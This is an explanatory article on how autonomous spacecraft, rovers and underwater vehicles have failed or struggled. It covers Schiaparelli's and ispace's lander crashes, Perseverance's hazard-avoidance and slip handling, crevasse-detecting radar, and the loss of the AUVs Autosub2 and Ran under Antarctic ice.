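The negative altitude then triggered the release of the parachute and back-shell, and the thrusters started two seconds later. The software was to switch them off once the lander's energy, computed from altitude and vertical speed, fell below a limit. Per kilogram, that energy is roughly v²/2 + gh, and at −3.6 kilometres in Martian gravity, gh is about −13,000 joules. Only a speed above 160 metres per second could have offset it. The thrusters therefore stopped as soon as their control logic allowed, after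 3 seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned burn as 30 seconds. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground some 34 seconds later at about 150 metres per second.

The board named four root causes:

1. The model of the parachute's dynamics was not conservative enough, so engineers expected much gentler motion than the lander experienced.
2. The saturation flag stayed up too long, and the navigation software handled saturation inadequately.
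3. The approach to detecting, isolating and recovering from failures was insufficient, as was the robustness of the design.
4. The project mismanaged its subcontractors and its acceptance of hardware. Nobody recorded how long the flag lasted at acceptance, and the team believed it was 15 milliseconds.

The duration of the saturation may have decided the outcome. At the same assumed rate, 15 milliseconds of saturation would have produced an error of about 2.5 degrees rather than 165. According to Tolker-Nielsen, the landing would then probably have succeeded, and nobody would have found the other root causes. A successful landing can therefore be weak evidence that its design assumptions were sound.

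The first cause was an error in the parachute model, which left out changes in the canopy's area during inflation. ESA's team relied on Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a simulated landing many times with randomly varied conditions, but every run used this same model. The board found that the missing area changes alone could explain the fast rotation. When NASA and JPL simulated the same deployment with a more detailed model, the rotation exceeded the IMU's limit in a significant number of runs. Even the original simulations had shown that rates above 150 degrees per second were possible, but engineers did not follow up with a worst-case analysis. Hardware tests could not check this case because the test bench could not feed simulated motion to the IMU.

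### HAKUTO-R Mission 2

ispace lost a second lander, Resilience, on 6 June 2025, again for lack of a correct altitude. This time the range finder supplied valid measurements too late for the lander to brake. *Moon Monday #228* puts the first correct readings at about a kilometre above the surface, and Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, at less than half a mile (800 metres).

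ispace (2025) traced the crash to the range finder's hardware and ruled out the guidance software, the propulsion and the power supply. The company found no sign that anyone had installed the instrument at the wrong angle or that the lander had tilted abnormally. It concluded that the range finder had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. It was a different model from the one on Mission 1, whose supplier had discontinued it.

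*Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) also reports that company officials said their software fixes after Mission 1 had worked. The lander came down very close to its target, which is good evidence that its guidance worked. It is weaker evidence that the software could now handle a sudden change in terrain, because the software had no valid altimeter readings to accept or reject for most of the descent.

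Mission 1's sensor worked but an assumption about the ground was false, whereas Mission 2's sensor didn't work as intended. This difference helps in deciding what to repair, but it doesn't fully explain the second crash. According to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*, neither lander had a visual sensor for judging its distance from the surface. Mission 2 therefore still depended on the assumption that one range finder would start working high enough above the ground.

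An external task force with members from NASA, ESA and the Japanese space agency JAXA also recommended changes beyond the instrument itself. Its seven recommendations, listed in ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026), include navigating by comparison with known terrain, selecting suppliers better, devoting more resources to testing, and improving the design and validation of fault detection.

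A lander whose altimeter fails does not always crash at high speed. Karlgaard and colleagues describe how the team behind the American lander IM-1 discovered, shortly before its descent in February 2024, that its laser altimeter was not operational. The team tried and failed to modify the software to use an experimental laser instrument on board instead, so the lander descended using only its IMU and camera-based tracking. It kept recording until touchdown, but toppled over.

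Flights since then have added little evidence. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reports that IM-2, the next lander from the same company, also toppled, while Firefly's Blue Ghost 1 fully succeeded. By 26 October, none of the four American landers that NASA had hoped would launch in 2026 had done so, and China had postponed Chang'e-7. ispace does not plan to fly again until 2027, so its latest changes have not been tested in a real landing.

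### Distrusting the sensor or the model

Mission 1 and Schiaparelli both crashed even though their altimeter readings were correct. Mission 1's software discarded the readings and Schiaparelli's kept using them, so a fixed rule about which source to trust would not have saved both landers. A large difference between reading and prediction may mean that the sensor has failed, that the estimate of the lander's motion is wrong, or that the terrain below has changed, and software can't distinguish these causes from the size of the difference alone.

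Removing the test would replace one danger with another. In the example above, K is 0.99, so a single reading that is 3 kilometres too low would lower the estimate by almost 3 kilometres. The software could then shut down the engine far above the ground. A better approach is to look for evidence that distinguishes between the explanations.

Later readings can help show whether an altimeter is faulty. Haydon and Brashar, of Sandia National Laboratories, distinguish snapshot monitors, which check one difference between measured and predicted values at a time, from sequence monitors, which check a run of them. Once a lander has crossed a crater wall onto level ground, its altimeter readings should fall at the rate the IMU predicts, with a constant offset of about 3 kilometres. A sensor producing random values wouldn't behave like that. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a faulty altimeter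 can also have a constant offset, but it would have been a good reason for Mission 1's software not to reject the altimeter's readings for the rest of the flight.

A Doppler sensor, which measures speed from the change in frequency of a reflected beam, would further narrow the possible explanations for a jump in measured altitude. The experimental instrument on IM-1 measured both distance and speed. As the lander flew over craters, some distance readings jumped, but Karlgaard and colleagues found no sizeable change in the speed readings. Steady speed readings during a jump in measured altitude therefore suggest that the lander has not moved abruptly, but they don't show whether the ground has dropped or the distance measurement has failed.

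A terrain map can help the software determine whether a sudden jump in measured altitude is real. The software would predict the jump by subtracting the mapped height of the ground from the lander's estimated height. After IM-1's flight, the same researchers combined its data with elevation maps with a resolution of 20 to 30 metres, and the modelled and measured distances agreed to within about 5 metres. They did this on Earth, knowing the landing point, whereas a lander in flight would have to estimate its horizontal position. If that estimate were off by several kilometres, the software would predict the crater wall too early or too late, and its filter might again reject a correct reading.

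Matching camera images to a map would help here, and would have given Mission 2 position data independent of the range finder. JAXA's SLIM lander used the technique to aim for an accuracy of about 100 metres, compared with several to tens of kilometres for conventional landings (JAXA, 2024). ispace intends to draw on that work. But image matching also needs a way to reject bad matches. In simulations from an orbit 100 kilometres up, *Deep Learning-Based Lunar Crater Terrain Relative Navigation* (2026) matched detected craters to a catalogue and discarded matches that implied inconsistent shifts. The system still used an altitude measurement to limit vertical drift.

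Schiaparelli's software could have detected its error without a map, because its estimates were physically impossible. Tolker-Nielsen recommends checking that altitude is never negative and that it doesn't change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second. The radar was also receiving echoes from the ground, which it could not have done if the lander had been nearly upside down, as its software estimated. A similar check could have exposed Mission 1's error, since a lander that keeps descending at a metre per second after its estimated altitude reaches zero should already have touched the ground. But by then the lander would have been 5 kilometres up and running low on fuel, so an alarm at the crater rim would have been far more useful.

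Schiaparelli's consistency check had already failed for five seconds, but the software had no other way to land, so detecting the contradiction would not have been enough. The board thought the lander could have used its radar to work out its tilt on two axes and might still have landed safely. But engineers would have had to write and test a separate landing mode for a navigation failure they had not foreseen.

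NASA also recommends a command that lets operators override the rejection test, and a backup trajectory estimate that no measurement has altered. The signal delay to the Moon is short enough that operators might be able to use such a command if they recognised the problem in time. On Mars the command would arrive too late, because Schiaparelli's whole descent was planned to last about six minutes and a signal's round trip takes at least that long.

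## Driving on sand, slopes and ice

A rover has to assess the ground for every metre it drives. NASA's Perseverance does this mainly by measuring the ground's shape with stereo cameras. This works well for rocks and ledges, but shape is a much poorer guide to whether the wheels will grip. In autumn 2024, on the wall of Jezero Crater, the rover struggled for three weeks on a slope that looked like ground it had crossed before, and it later failed to reach another site.

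### How Perseverance chooses a path

*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes the planning cycle of the rover's path planner, Enhanced Navigation (ENav). Two cameras photograph the same scene from slightly different positions, and the software calculates the distance to each point from the shift between the two images. It sorts the points into a grid centred on the rover and gives each cell the average height of its points. ENav then derives a coarser cost map from this height map. A cell has a higher cost if the ground is tilted or rough, and an infinite cost if the tilt is extreme or operators have marked the area as a keep-out zone. Ground that the cameras have not yet covered has a higher cost than known flat ground, but ENav may still plan a path across it.

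Perseverance can't steer while it drives, so it moves in arcs of fixed curvature. In the configuration that Abcouwer and colleagues tested, ENav combines 14 starting options (13 turns on the spot or no turn) with 11 arcs of 3 metres, then another 11. This gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 candidate paths, each reaching about 6 metres ahead. ENav ranks them by the time they take, the penalty for the cells they cross and the estimated penalty for getting from their far end to the goal. It then runs a safety check, Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), on the paths in order, starting with the best-ranked. Once it has found a safe path and reached a limit on the number of checks, it selects the best path so far. The rover drives only the first metre of that path before it takes new images and plans again.

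The ranking matters because the rover's computer is slow. One ACE check takes an estimated 10 to 20 milliseconds, and checking all 1,694 paths every 25 centimetres would take more than three minutes. Perseverance plans its next path while driving, so if that path isn't ready when the rover finishes the current metre, it has to stop and wait.

According to *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020), ENav plans each step while the rover is driving, starting from the predicted end of the current step. Its newest terrain data come from images taken before the current step began. Wheel slip is the largest source of error in the prediction, so the software uses the latest position estimate to check the chosen motion again just before the rover carries it out. Planning while driving makes the rover much faster. Its predecessor Curiosity averages 11.3 metres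 an hour when it uses both visual odometry and hazard avoidance, while Perseverance has averaged about 93.

### What the clearance check guarantees

Earlier Mars rovers used a simpler test that treated the rover as a disc and required its centre to stay at least one radius from every obstacle. The rover could therefore never straddle a rock, even one low enough to pass under its body. McHenry and colleagues found that this made it almost impossible to find a 100-metre path where rocks cover 15% of the ground.

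ACE considers where each wheel will stand. Calculating exactly how six wheels on a jointed suspension settle on rough ground takes many rounds of approximation, which is too slow for the rover. Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, compute worst cases instead:

1. Around each wheel, ACE draws a box big enough to contain the wheel's footprint at any likely tilt.
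2. It finds the lowest and highest ground in each box.
3. It works through the geometry of the suspension to find the most extreme body tilt, suspension angles and ground clearance that those heights allow.
4. It rejects the position if any of these extremes breaks a limit, or if the heights within one wheel's box differ too much.

The sideways tilt, or roll, shows how the bounds work. The rover's body hangs between two joints, one on each side. If the joints are a distance d apart, at heights h_L and h_R, the roll φ follows from

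sin φ = (h_L − h_R) / d

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 1.2 metres and that the ground could leave the left joint 0 to 10 centimetres above some level and the right joint 0 to 20 centimetres above it. The height difference divided by d then ranges from 0.1/1.2 to −0.2/1.2, so the roll lies between 4.8 degrees one way and 9.6 degrees the other. If the limit were 8 degrees, ACE would reject the position, although the rover might settle almost level.

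ACE is meant to err towards rejecting safe paths, which wastes time, because accepting an unsafe path could end the mission. In one simulation by Otsu and colleagues, its upper bound on pitch was about 10 degrees when the true pitch was about 1 degree, because a large rock lay inside a wheel's box but the wheel never climbed it.

The guarantee holds only if the height map is correct. When Otsu and colleagues drove a test rover over 130 metres of sloping ground at JPL, its true state was within the bounds in 98.74% of samples. Errors in the stereo measurements caused the violations, the worst of which exceeded the bounds by about 3 degrees of tilt and 12 millimetres of clearance. Allowing for a height error of 15 millimetres raised the share of samples within the bounds to 100%. The drive was a short one on which to base a general margin, but a longer campaign with a rover built much like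 Perseverance also found only occasional violations.

Cautious navigation can keep a robot from reaching its goal on difficult ground. In simulations reported in *MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022), ENav reached its goal in every trial on easy terrain but in only 69.9% of trials on complex terrain, and it often found no path where one existed. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues) reports that on Mars, from sol 1096, ENav's conservative settings could find no way through the most challenging terrain the rover had met, and people guided it by hand for two months. Yet in 2023 the same software had crossed a field of boulders denser than anything the rover had encountered before, according to *NASA's Perseverance rover sets record for longest Mars drive on autopilot*. The two months of manual driving slowed the mission but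 did not harm the rover, and ENav's designers had chosen to accept that kind of failure.

### Hazards that have no shape

ACE calculates where the wheels will rest from the ground surface that the cameras measured, so the predicted positions will be wrong if the ground gives way. Otsu and colleagues acknowledge that, depending on the terrain, truly conservative bounds may have to allow for sinking, slipping and deforming soil.

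Perseverance's navigation software, ENav, represents terrain only as geometry, as Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues explain in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, so people have to mark possible sand traps before a drive. They also choose the general route. In 2022 the team wanted to reach an ancient river delta quickly and could either cross a field of sand ripples or drive 4.8 kilometres around it. Crossing was shorter but would have taken more days of driving, with a higher risk of faults, so they went around. Perseverance covered 5,063 metres in 31 sols, more than in the previous 13 months, and ENav planned 94.8% of the driving. The result is good evidence that ENav handles rocks well, but little evidence of how it handles sand, because people had kept the rover away from the worst of it.

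Rocks can also be misleading, because a height map shows only the part above the surface. On sols 896 to 899, three of Perseverance's steering motors faulted while the rover was turning in place. In two of these cases, the wheels had pushed against rocks that did not move. Verma and colleagues compare these rocks to icebergs, with a small visible tip and a large part fixed underground.

The stalls also revealed that some brakes closed while their motors were still turning too fast, which can damage both. Engineers allow each motor five such events over the mission, and one motor had three in 156 sols. The team stopped driving until it had found the cause and changed the motor settings. Maimone and colleagues report that after the climb in October 2024, the steering motors began to fault on easy ground because the new settings made the software stop tracking the motors' positions too early.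 A further change to the settings fixed this.

### Slip

Slip is the share of commanded wheel travel that produces no forward motion. If v is the rover's true speed and w the speed of the wheel's rim, then

s = 1 − v / w

Perseverance's wheels turn at up to 4.2 centimetres per second. At that speed and 94% slip, the rover moves forward at 0.06 × 4.2, or about 0.25, centimetres per second. A metre of progress takes 1/0.06, or nearly 17, metres of wheel travel and more than six and a half minutes, compared with 24 seconds without slip. The wheel travel needed per metre of progress increases most steeply at high slip. It is only 1.25 metres at 20% slip and 2 metres at 50%. If the rover slides backward while its wheels drive forward, slip exceeds 100%.

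Wheel slip costs a rover time, but the greater danger is that the rover gets stuck. A wheel that spins in loose soil digs itself in, and as it sinks it has to push against more soil, which makes it slip more. Perseverance therefore compares the motion it measures by visual odometry with the motion of its wheels, and stops if slip exceeds a limit. For the last drive across the featureless stretch near Lookout Hill, operators required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. They chose that distance because, according to its design specifications, the rover can still free itself after 20 metres of wheel travel without any progress, and the ground there was also firm.

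Two earlier rovers got stuck in sand, one without such a check and the other in soil too weak for a check to help. In April 2005 Opportunity drove into a sand ripple about 30 centimetres high. It was not measuring its slip, so its wheels kept turning and dug themselves in. The team freed it in early June and afterwards had it check its slip regularly on such ground. In spring 2009 the wheels of its twin, Spirit, broke through a crust into soft sand. One of Spirit's six wheels had stopped working three years earlier, and another failed during the attempts to drive out. NASA stopped trying to free it in January 2010. Unable to move, Spirit could not tilt its solar panels toward the low winter Sun, and it stopped transmitting that March.

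### The climb out of Jezero Crater

On 28 September 2024 Perseverance started up a slope that its team called Summerland Trail. The soil was far less cohesive than it looked, and one drive after another ended in a fault. The planners had chosen the route as a "relatively obstacle-free path", in NASA's words, and expected it to be simple. Its gradient was moderate, at 15 to 20 degrees, and its surface looked much like the loose ground that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before.

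JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Looks Back While Climbing Slippery Slope* (2024) describes the slope's surface as loosely packed dust and sand under a thin, brittle crust. On several days the rover covered only about half the distance it would have on firmer ground, a slip of roughly 50%. On one day it completed just 20% of its planned route. Rover planner Camden Miller said that Mars rovers had driven on steeper ground and on more slippery ground, but never on both at once at this scale.

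On 3 October the team began testing ways to give Perseverance more grip. The rover drove backward, which can improve the traction of its suspension, and drove across the slope in switchbacks. It also tried the northern edge of the trail, where rocks were showing through. All three methods helped, but the northern edge helped most, probably because larger rocks lay close to the surface. The rover reached the top of the trail on 21 October.

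The planners also relaxed the software's limits. Summerland Trail was the first place on Mars where Perseverance used slip tables, which allowed full autonomous navigation with slip limits above 50%. A slip table typically lists how much slip to expect at each slope angle. Planning software can use these figures to predict more accurately where the next step will end, and to treat heavy slip on a steep slope as normal instead of as a fault. The team also widened the limits on unexpected turning for drives that people had planned step by step, because the rover tended to twist as it crossed the loose slope.

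A higher limit assumes that the rover can slip badly without getting stuck. That assumption held on Summerland Trail, but the higher limit left less warning before the wheels dug in. Slope is also a poor guide to how large the margin should be, because a table that is right for one kind of soil can be badly wrong for another. In November the rover was slipping on sandy ground with an average slope of only 10 degrees, according to JPL's *Perseverance Views Slippery Terrain* (2024), while Curiosity and Opportunity had climbed hills at least 10 degrees steeper than Summerland Trail.

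Scientists wanted to reach an area of bedrock at Midtoya, on the western side of the crater rim, but the route crossed sand with small, loose rocks that gave the wheels little grip. On slopes of around 20 degrees, about as steep as Summerland Trail, slip exceeded 94%. No adjustment reduced it enough, so the science team abandoned the site.

Software that compared new images with familiar ones would probably have raised no alarm at Summerland Trail, because the images were familiar. But turning the wheels had a different effect there, which the rover could measure only by driving onto the slope. That measurement allowed the rover to stop before it got stuck, so people had time to look for another way up.

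### How much of the driving is autonomous

Maimone and colleagues divide Perseverance's driving up to 11 December 2025, about 42.3 kilometres in all, by mode:

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | Maps the terrain and drives around hazards and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75.28% |
| UNGUARDED | Follows the path sent from Earth, whatever its own map shows | 9,911 m | 23.42% |
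| GUARDED | Follows the path sent from Earth but stops before a hazard | 257 m | 0.61% |
| AVOID_KOZ | Avoids only the keep-out zones that people have marked | 0 m | 0% |

The same paper reports that the rover has done over 90% of its driving autonomously, although the mode that avoids hazards accounts for only about 75%. The total is higher because Verma and colleagues count a drive as autonomous if the rover was mapping the terrain, even in UNGUARDED mode, where the map doesn't affect the path. Up to September 2024, AVOID_ALL made up 75.08% of the distance, GUARDED 0.61%, and UNGUARDED driving with terrain mapping 15.31%, which adds up to 91%. IFLScience quotes a more exact statement from the mission, which says that about 90% of the driving "used ENav to evaluate the terrain".

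The 75% figure is more useful for judging the software's reliability, because the rover chooses its own way around obstacles only in AVOID_ALL mode. But that figure doesn't show how ENav would perform on randomly chosen ground. Operators take over where they expect ENav to struggle, as they did for two months after sol 1096, so the hardest ground is probably underrepresented in the 31.9 kilometres. People also normally plan the overall route, although NASA (2026) reports that generative AI planned it for two drives in December 2025.

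Perseverance has since driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. On 11 October 2026, its 2,006th sol, its odometer reached 45.22 kilometres and passed Opportunity's 45.16, as collectSPACE reports in *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). JPL's *NASA's HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026) says that the rover completed 42.195 kilometres, the length of a marathon, only in June 2026. The figure of 42.3 kilometres for December 2025 therefore evidently comes from a different count, and subtracting it from the October total would be misleading. Slip may explain the difference, since Maimone and colleagues add up the distance that operators commanded, and a slipping rover travels less than that.

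### Crevasses under snow

Snow on an ice sheet can look solid but cover a crevasse, a crack that forms as moving ice stretches and can be tens of metres deep. Wind packs snow across the opening until it forms a bridge, which may be level with the snow around it. A stereo camera would then show flat ground, and a clearance check like ACE would accept it because every wheel would have a surface to rest on. The bridge's strength depends on its thickness and density, which images of the surface don't show.

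Radar can look below the surface. A ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses downward and records the echoes, which come from places where the density of the snow or ice changes. The pulses travel through packed snow at roughly 0.2 metres per nanosecond. If an object lies at depth d and the antenna is a horizontal distance x away from the point above it, the echo returns after

t = 2 √(d² + x²) / v

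where v is the speed of the pulse. For an object 5 metres down, the echo takes 50 nanoseconds when the antenna is directly overhead and about 71 when it is 5 metres to one side. As the antenna passes over, the echoes therefore trace a curve, a hyperbola with its peak above the object. Undisturbed snow produces long, nearly level lines, one for each buried layer. At a crevasse these lines break off or sag, and the edges of the crack often produce hyperbolas.

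Supply convoys in Antarctica and Greenland have long relied on a crew in a tractor that pushes a radar antenna ahead on a boom to detect crevasses. Someone watches the screen and has to recognise a crevasse in time for the driver to stop, so a missed echo endangers the crew. Researchers from Dartmouth College and the US Army's Cold Regions Research and Engineering Laboratory built a robot called Yeti to do the survey instead. The battery-powered, four-wheel-drive rover weighs roughly 80 kilograms and tows its antenna on a sled. It recorded hundreds of crevasse crossings on the two ice sheets in the early 2010s. At the South Pole it also helped find a buried building that earlier surveys had missed.

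Yeti follows a list of satellite-navigation waypoints and does not steer around crevasses. It relies on being light enough to cross snow bridges that would collapse under a tractor, and people use its radar data to plan a route for the heavier vehicles. Radar covers only a narrow strip and can miss a crevasse that runs alongside the track, so it helps that a robot can drive closely spaced parallel lines without tiring. The map goes out of date as the ice moves and new cracks open, so crews have to repeat the survey.

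The researchers also trained software to recognise crevasses in the radar images. A rover would need such software to stop by itself. But the software alone would not protect a rover built like Yeti, because the antenna trails behind the rover, so its wheels are already on the snow bridge when the first clear echo arrives.

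## Underwater vehicles in the deep sea and beneath ice

Yeti can follow satellite-navigation waypoints because it drives on top of the ice. Radio signals don't travel far in seawater, so an AUV has to work out its position from its own motion and from sound. In open water, the vehicle can usually correct a poor estimate by surfacing to get a satellite fix. It can't do that under an ice shelf, the floating edge of a glacier or ice sheet. British researchers lost the AUV Autosub2 under an ice shelf in 2005, and Swedish researchers lost Ran under another in 2024.

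### Navigation by gyroscope and sound

Like a rover using visual odometry, an AUV on a long run under ice adds up its movements, but it calculates them from its heading and speed (dead reckoning). One of the two instruments that modern vehicles use for this is a fibre-optic gyroscope, which is sensitive enough to detect the Earth's rotation and find true north from it (King, 2021, *Robotic exploration beneath the ice*). Finding north becomes harder towards the poles because the horizontal part of the Earth's rotation shrinks with the cosine of the latitude. At 70 degrees south, where Autosub2 disappeared, a given gyroscope error causes about three times the heading error that it would at the equator.

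The other instrument is a Doppler velocity log, which sends pulses of sound towards the seabed along several slanted beams. If the vehicle is moving forward, the echo of a forward-pointing beam returns at a slightly higher frequency. The difference is

Δf = 2 f v sin α / c

where f is the frequency of the pulse, v the vehicle's speed, α the angle between the beam and the vertical, and c the speed of sound in water, roughly 1,500 metres per second. A record at the British Oceanographic Data Centre (BODC) lists a 150-kilohertz log for Autosub2. At 1.5 metres per second, with a beam angle of 30 degrees, the echo is 150 hertz higher than the pulse, a change of one part in a thousand. A backward-pointing beam shows the opposite change, and subtracting one from the other cancels the effect of vertical motion.

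A log of this kind can measure speed over the seabed only from a few hundred metres away. Where the seabed is deeper, the vehicle can point a second log up at the ice. The Australian AUV nupiri muka carried one, and engineers from its manufacturer, International Submarine Engineering, argue in *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)*, published in Marine Technology News, that the vehicle might not have found its way home without it. But sea ice drifts, and if it moves 5 kilometres a day, a log that tracks it misstates the speed over the seabed by about 0.06 metres per second, which adds up to a position error of about 2 kilometres in ten hours. With neither seabed nor ice in range, the vehicle can measure only its speed through the water, and a current can carry it off course without changing that reading. McPhail, an engineer on the Autosub team, names strong currents,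 a seabed out of range and a low-cost compass as obstacles to accurate navigation on one polar deployment.

Sound can also give a position directly. In ultra-short baseline (USBL) positioning, a ship sends a pulse, the vehicle replies, and the travel time gives the distance. Small differences in when the reply reaches each of a cluster of receivers under the hull give the direction. The vehicle can also measure its distance from several transponders that the crew placed on the seabed. King puts the range of acoustic beacons at tens of kilometres, and ice often makes it impossible to place them where the vehicle needs them. Autosub2's ordinary tracking system reached only about 3 kilometres.

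### How the error grows on a long run

Suppose an AUV travels 25 kilometres in under an ice shelf and returns along the same line. Its heading is wrong by 0.2 degrees, and its log reads 0.5% low, so it travels slightly farther than its software calculates. At the turning point its position error is

- 25,000 × sin 0.2° ≈ 87 metres to one side
- 25,000 × 0.005 = 125 metres too far along the track

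or about 150 metres in all. If neither instrument error changes, both position errors cancel on the way back, because the vehicle repeats them in the opposite direction.

Instrument errors that differ between the two legs don't cancel. If the log reads 1.5% low on the return leg and the heading error has grown to 0.5 degrees, the vehicle finishes 250 metres too far along the track and about 130 metres to the side, some 280 metres from the position its software calculated. The error can be larger if the vehicle can no longer detect the seabed. Two hours in an unmeasured current of 0.1 metres per second would add 720 metres.

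Autosub2's first mission under the Fimbul Ice Shelf, on 13 February 2005, produced an error of similar size. According to Nicholls's *JR097 Cruise Report*, the vehicle surfaced after almost 11 hours, 400 metres from its estimated position. The error was 0.8% of the distance travelled, four times what the team had expected. The engineers thought the log had probably been less accurate on the return leg because the vehicle was 300 to 400 metres above the seabed, compared with 150 metres on the way in. They had planned for some error by placing the recovery point farther from the ice than the starting point, so the vehicle came up in open water.

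### Why floating up is not enough

AUVs are often slightly buoyant and carry weights that they can drop. If something goes wrong in open water, the vehicle drops its weights, floats up and reports its position by satellite. Surfacing requires no navigation, and a buoyant vehicle will rise even if it loses all power. *Eliciting expert judgement for the probability of AUV loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) describes sinking to the seabed as a second option where the water is shallow enough for the hull to survive.

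Both responses work only if a ship can then reach the vehicle. Under an ice shelf, a vehicle that floats up comes to rest against the underside of the ice. It has no satellite link, and the ice is too thick for any ship to break. King writes that "there are no rescue plans" for an AUV trapped there, and that even an otherwise harmless fault can lead to the total loss of the vehicle.

Engineers therefore usually design vehicles to turn back when a fault occurs under ice. Nupiri muka begins each mission with a spiral dive directly below its ship, then waits at a safe location until it receives an acoustic command to go in. If a fault occurs on the way, or a reading goes outside its permitted range, the vehicle returns to that location. If its sonar detects an obstacle, it first tries to pass above or below it and turns back only if it can't. Its manufacturer also describes limits on where the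 vehicle may go and how long each stage may take, and a check that it still has enough energy to return.

Where possible, the team also rehearses by first running nupiri muka on a shortened mission that stops just before the ice edge, which should reveal most human and systematic errors. An open-water test of Autosub2 revealed such an error two days before the vehicle's first run under the Fimbul Ice Shelf. Someone had loaded the wrong version of the mission script, and the vehicle headed north as soon as it dived. A timer ended the mission and the vehicle surfaced an hour later. The same mistake could have been much more serious under the ice shelf.

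An AUV that turns back usually retraces its route because it has already found that way clear, but moving sea ice can block it. *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (Pebody, 2008) describes how Autosub2 was returning from a 144-kilometre Arctic mission in August 2004 when it met a deep ridge of ice that had drifted across its route. The vehicle found a way around after three attempts.

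If the exit moves, the vehicle needs a signal to follow. In 2010, two AUVs on Canada's Project Cornerstone surveyed 1,000 kilometres under Arctic ice, although the hole they had to return through drifted several kilometres a day. Their manufacturer says they could home in on a beacon from up to 100 kilometres away. They could also adjust their ballast to park against the ice and wait for a remotely operated vehicle to take them the rest of the way.

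A vehicle homing on an acoustic beacon can lose the signal at close range if the sound arrives at too steep an angle. In a 2005 test, Autosub2 followed its ship's beacon from 1,000 metres away but lost the signal at around 300 metres, probably because it was 100 metres deeper than the beacon. To avoid this, the team chose a homing depth only slightly below the beacon.

Turning back and homing require power, propulsion and a working computer, so a vehicle that loses any of these under an ice shelf has no good options left.

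### The loss of Autosub2

On 16 February 2005, Autosub2 dived for its second mission under the Fimbul Ice Shelf. It was again to travel about 25 kilometres in, this time rising and sinking between the seabed and the ice to sample the water, and then map the underside of the ice on the way out. While the vehicle circled at the starting point, the team checked its systems by acoustic link. One control surface was at a slightly high angle, but a second check gave a normal value, and the team sent the start command at 07:48.

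Autosub2 carried an emergency beacon that normally sent a signal every 10 minutes. The team heard it until 08:23, when the vehicle was about 2 kilometres under the ice and on course. The ship then left to do other work. When it returned, six hours after the start of the mission, the beacon was transmitting every minute.

An abort causes the beacon's transmitter to drop on a 15-metre cable, and a switch detects the drop and changes the signal interval to one minute. But Nicholls notes that the transmitter also drops if its release circuit loses power or after an extreme mechanical shock. The one-minute interval therefore showed that the transmitter had dropped, but not necessarily because of an abort.

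The team measured the signal's arrival time at three places and located the vehicle 17.5 kilometres from its starting point and only 194 metres from its planned track, so its navigation had evidently been working. The vehicle was due to return along the same line, so its position alone doesn't show whether it stopped on the way in or out. Five days later a second fix was within 250 metres of the first, close enough to be measurement error. The beacon's clock had drifted by 1.72 seconds, enough time for sound to travel about 2.5 kilometres. Autosub2 was under 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the edge. In the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action*, the operator says there was no chance of recovering it, but hopes the ice may one day break off and release it.

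*Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) concludes that a technical failure in the vehicle caused the loss. The inquiry board considered an abort command and a loss of power equally likely, and could not determine which had occurred without examining the vehicle. The beacon did not help distinguish between them, because either could have made the transmitter drop.

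The board also estimated where the original fault had most likely arisen:

| Origin of the fault | Estimated likelihood |
|---|---|
| Manufacture or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operation | 7% |
| External factors | 1% |

These percentages are expert judgements, not failure frequencies. Griffiths and Trembanis explain that the inquiry had its experts agree on a single judgement as a group, a method with a known risk of groupthink. The board's ranking is still informative, particularly the 1% for external factors. In the board's view, the ice probably did not cause the fault, but it led to the loss of Autosub2, which would probably have survived the same fault in open water.

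Autosub2 had many electrical connections and many places where water could leak in, so the board recommended special attention to connectors and wiring, and strict quality control during manufacture and assembly. It accepted that the development team's engineering was sound, but called the lack of a formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk a major management weakness. The board recommended a risk management strategy and a reliability analysis before any further campaign. This work later included asking experts to estimate the chance of losing the next vehicle, Autosub3.

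After modifications and tests to make it more reliable, Autosub3 completed six missions beneath the ice shelf of Pine Island Glacier in January 2009. McPhail, Furlong and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV*, report that it covered 510 kilometres under the ice, went as far as 60 kilometres in, and had a "close scrape" on the fourth mission. The campaign is encouraging, but a vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of loss on each mission would still return from six in a row about half the time.

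### The loss of Ran

Ran, a seven-metre AUV owned by the University of Gothenburg, disappeared under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica, where it already had a good record. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, whose research it supported, reports that in 2022 Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres there in 27 days and reached 17 kilometres into the cavity beneath the ice.

The known facts about the loss are few. On the last planned dive of an expedition in early 2024, Ran went under the Dotson Ice Shelf on a pre-programmed route and did not appear at the meeting point. It had no continuous contact with its ship during such dives. The crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing. (The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration dates the disappearance to the first weekend of February, while the university later gave January.)

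The rest is inference. Expedition leader Anna Wåhlin said Ran was "very likely" still deep under the ice shelf. In the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, she says the team suspects that the vehicle ran into trouble and that something then kept it from getting out. A collision, a power failure or a large navigation error would all fit the evidence. Wåhlin compared the search for Ran to looking for a needle "without even knowing where the haystack is", whereas Autosub2's beacon had at least given its team a position.

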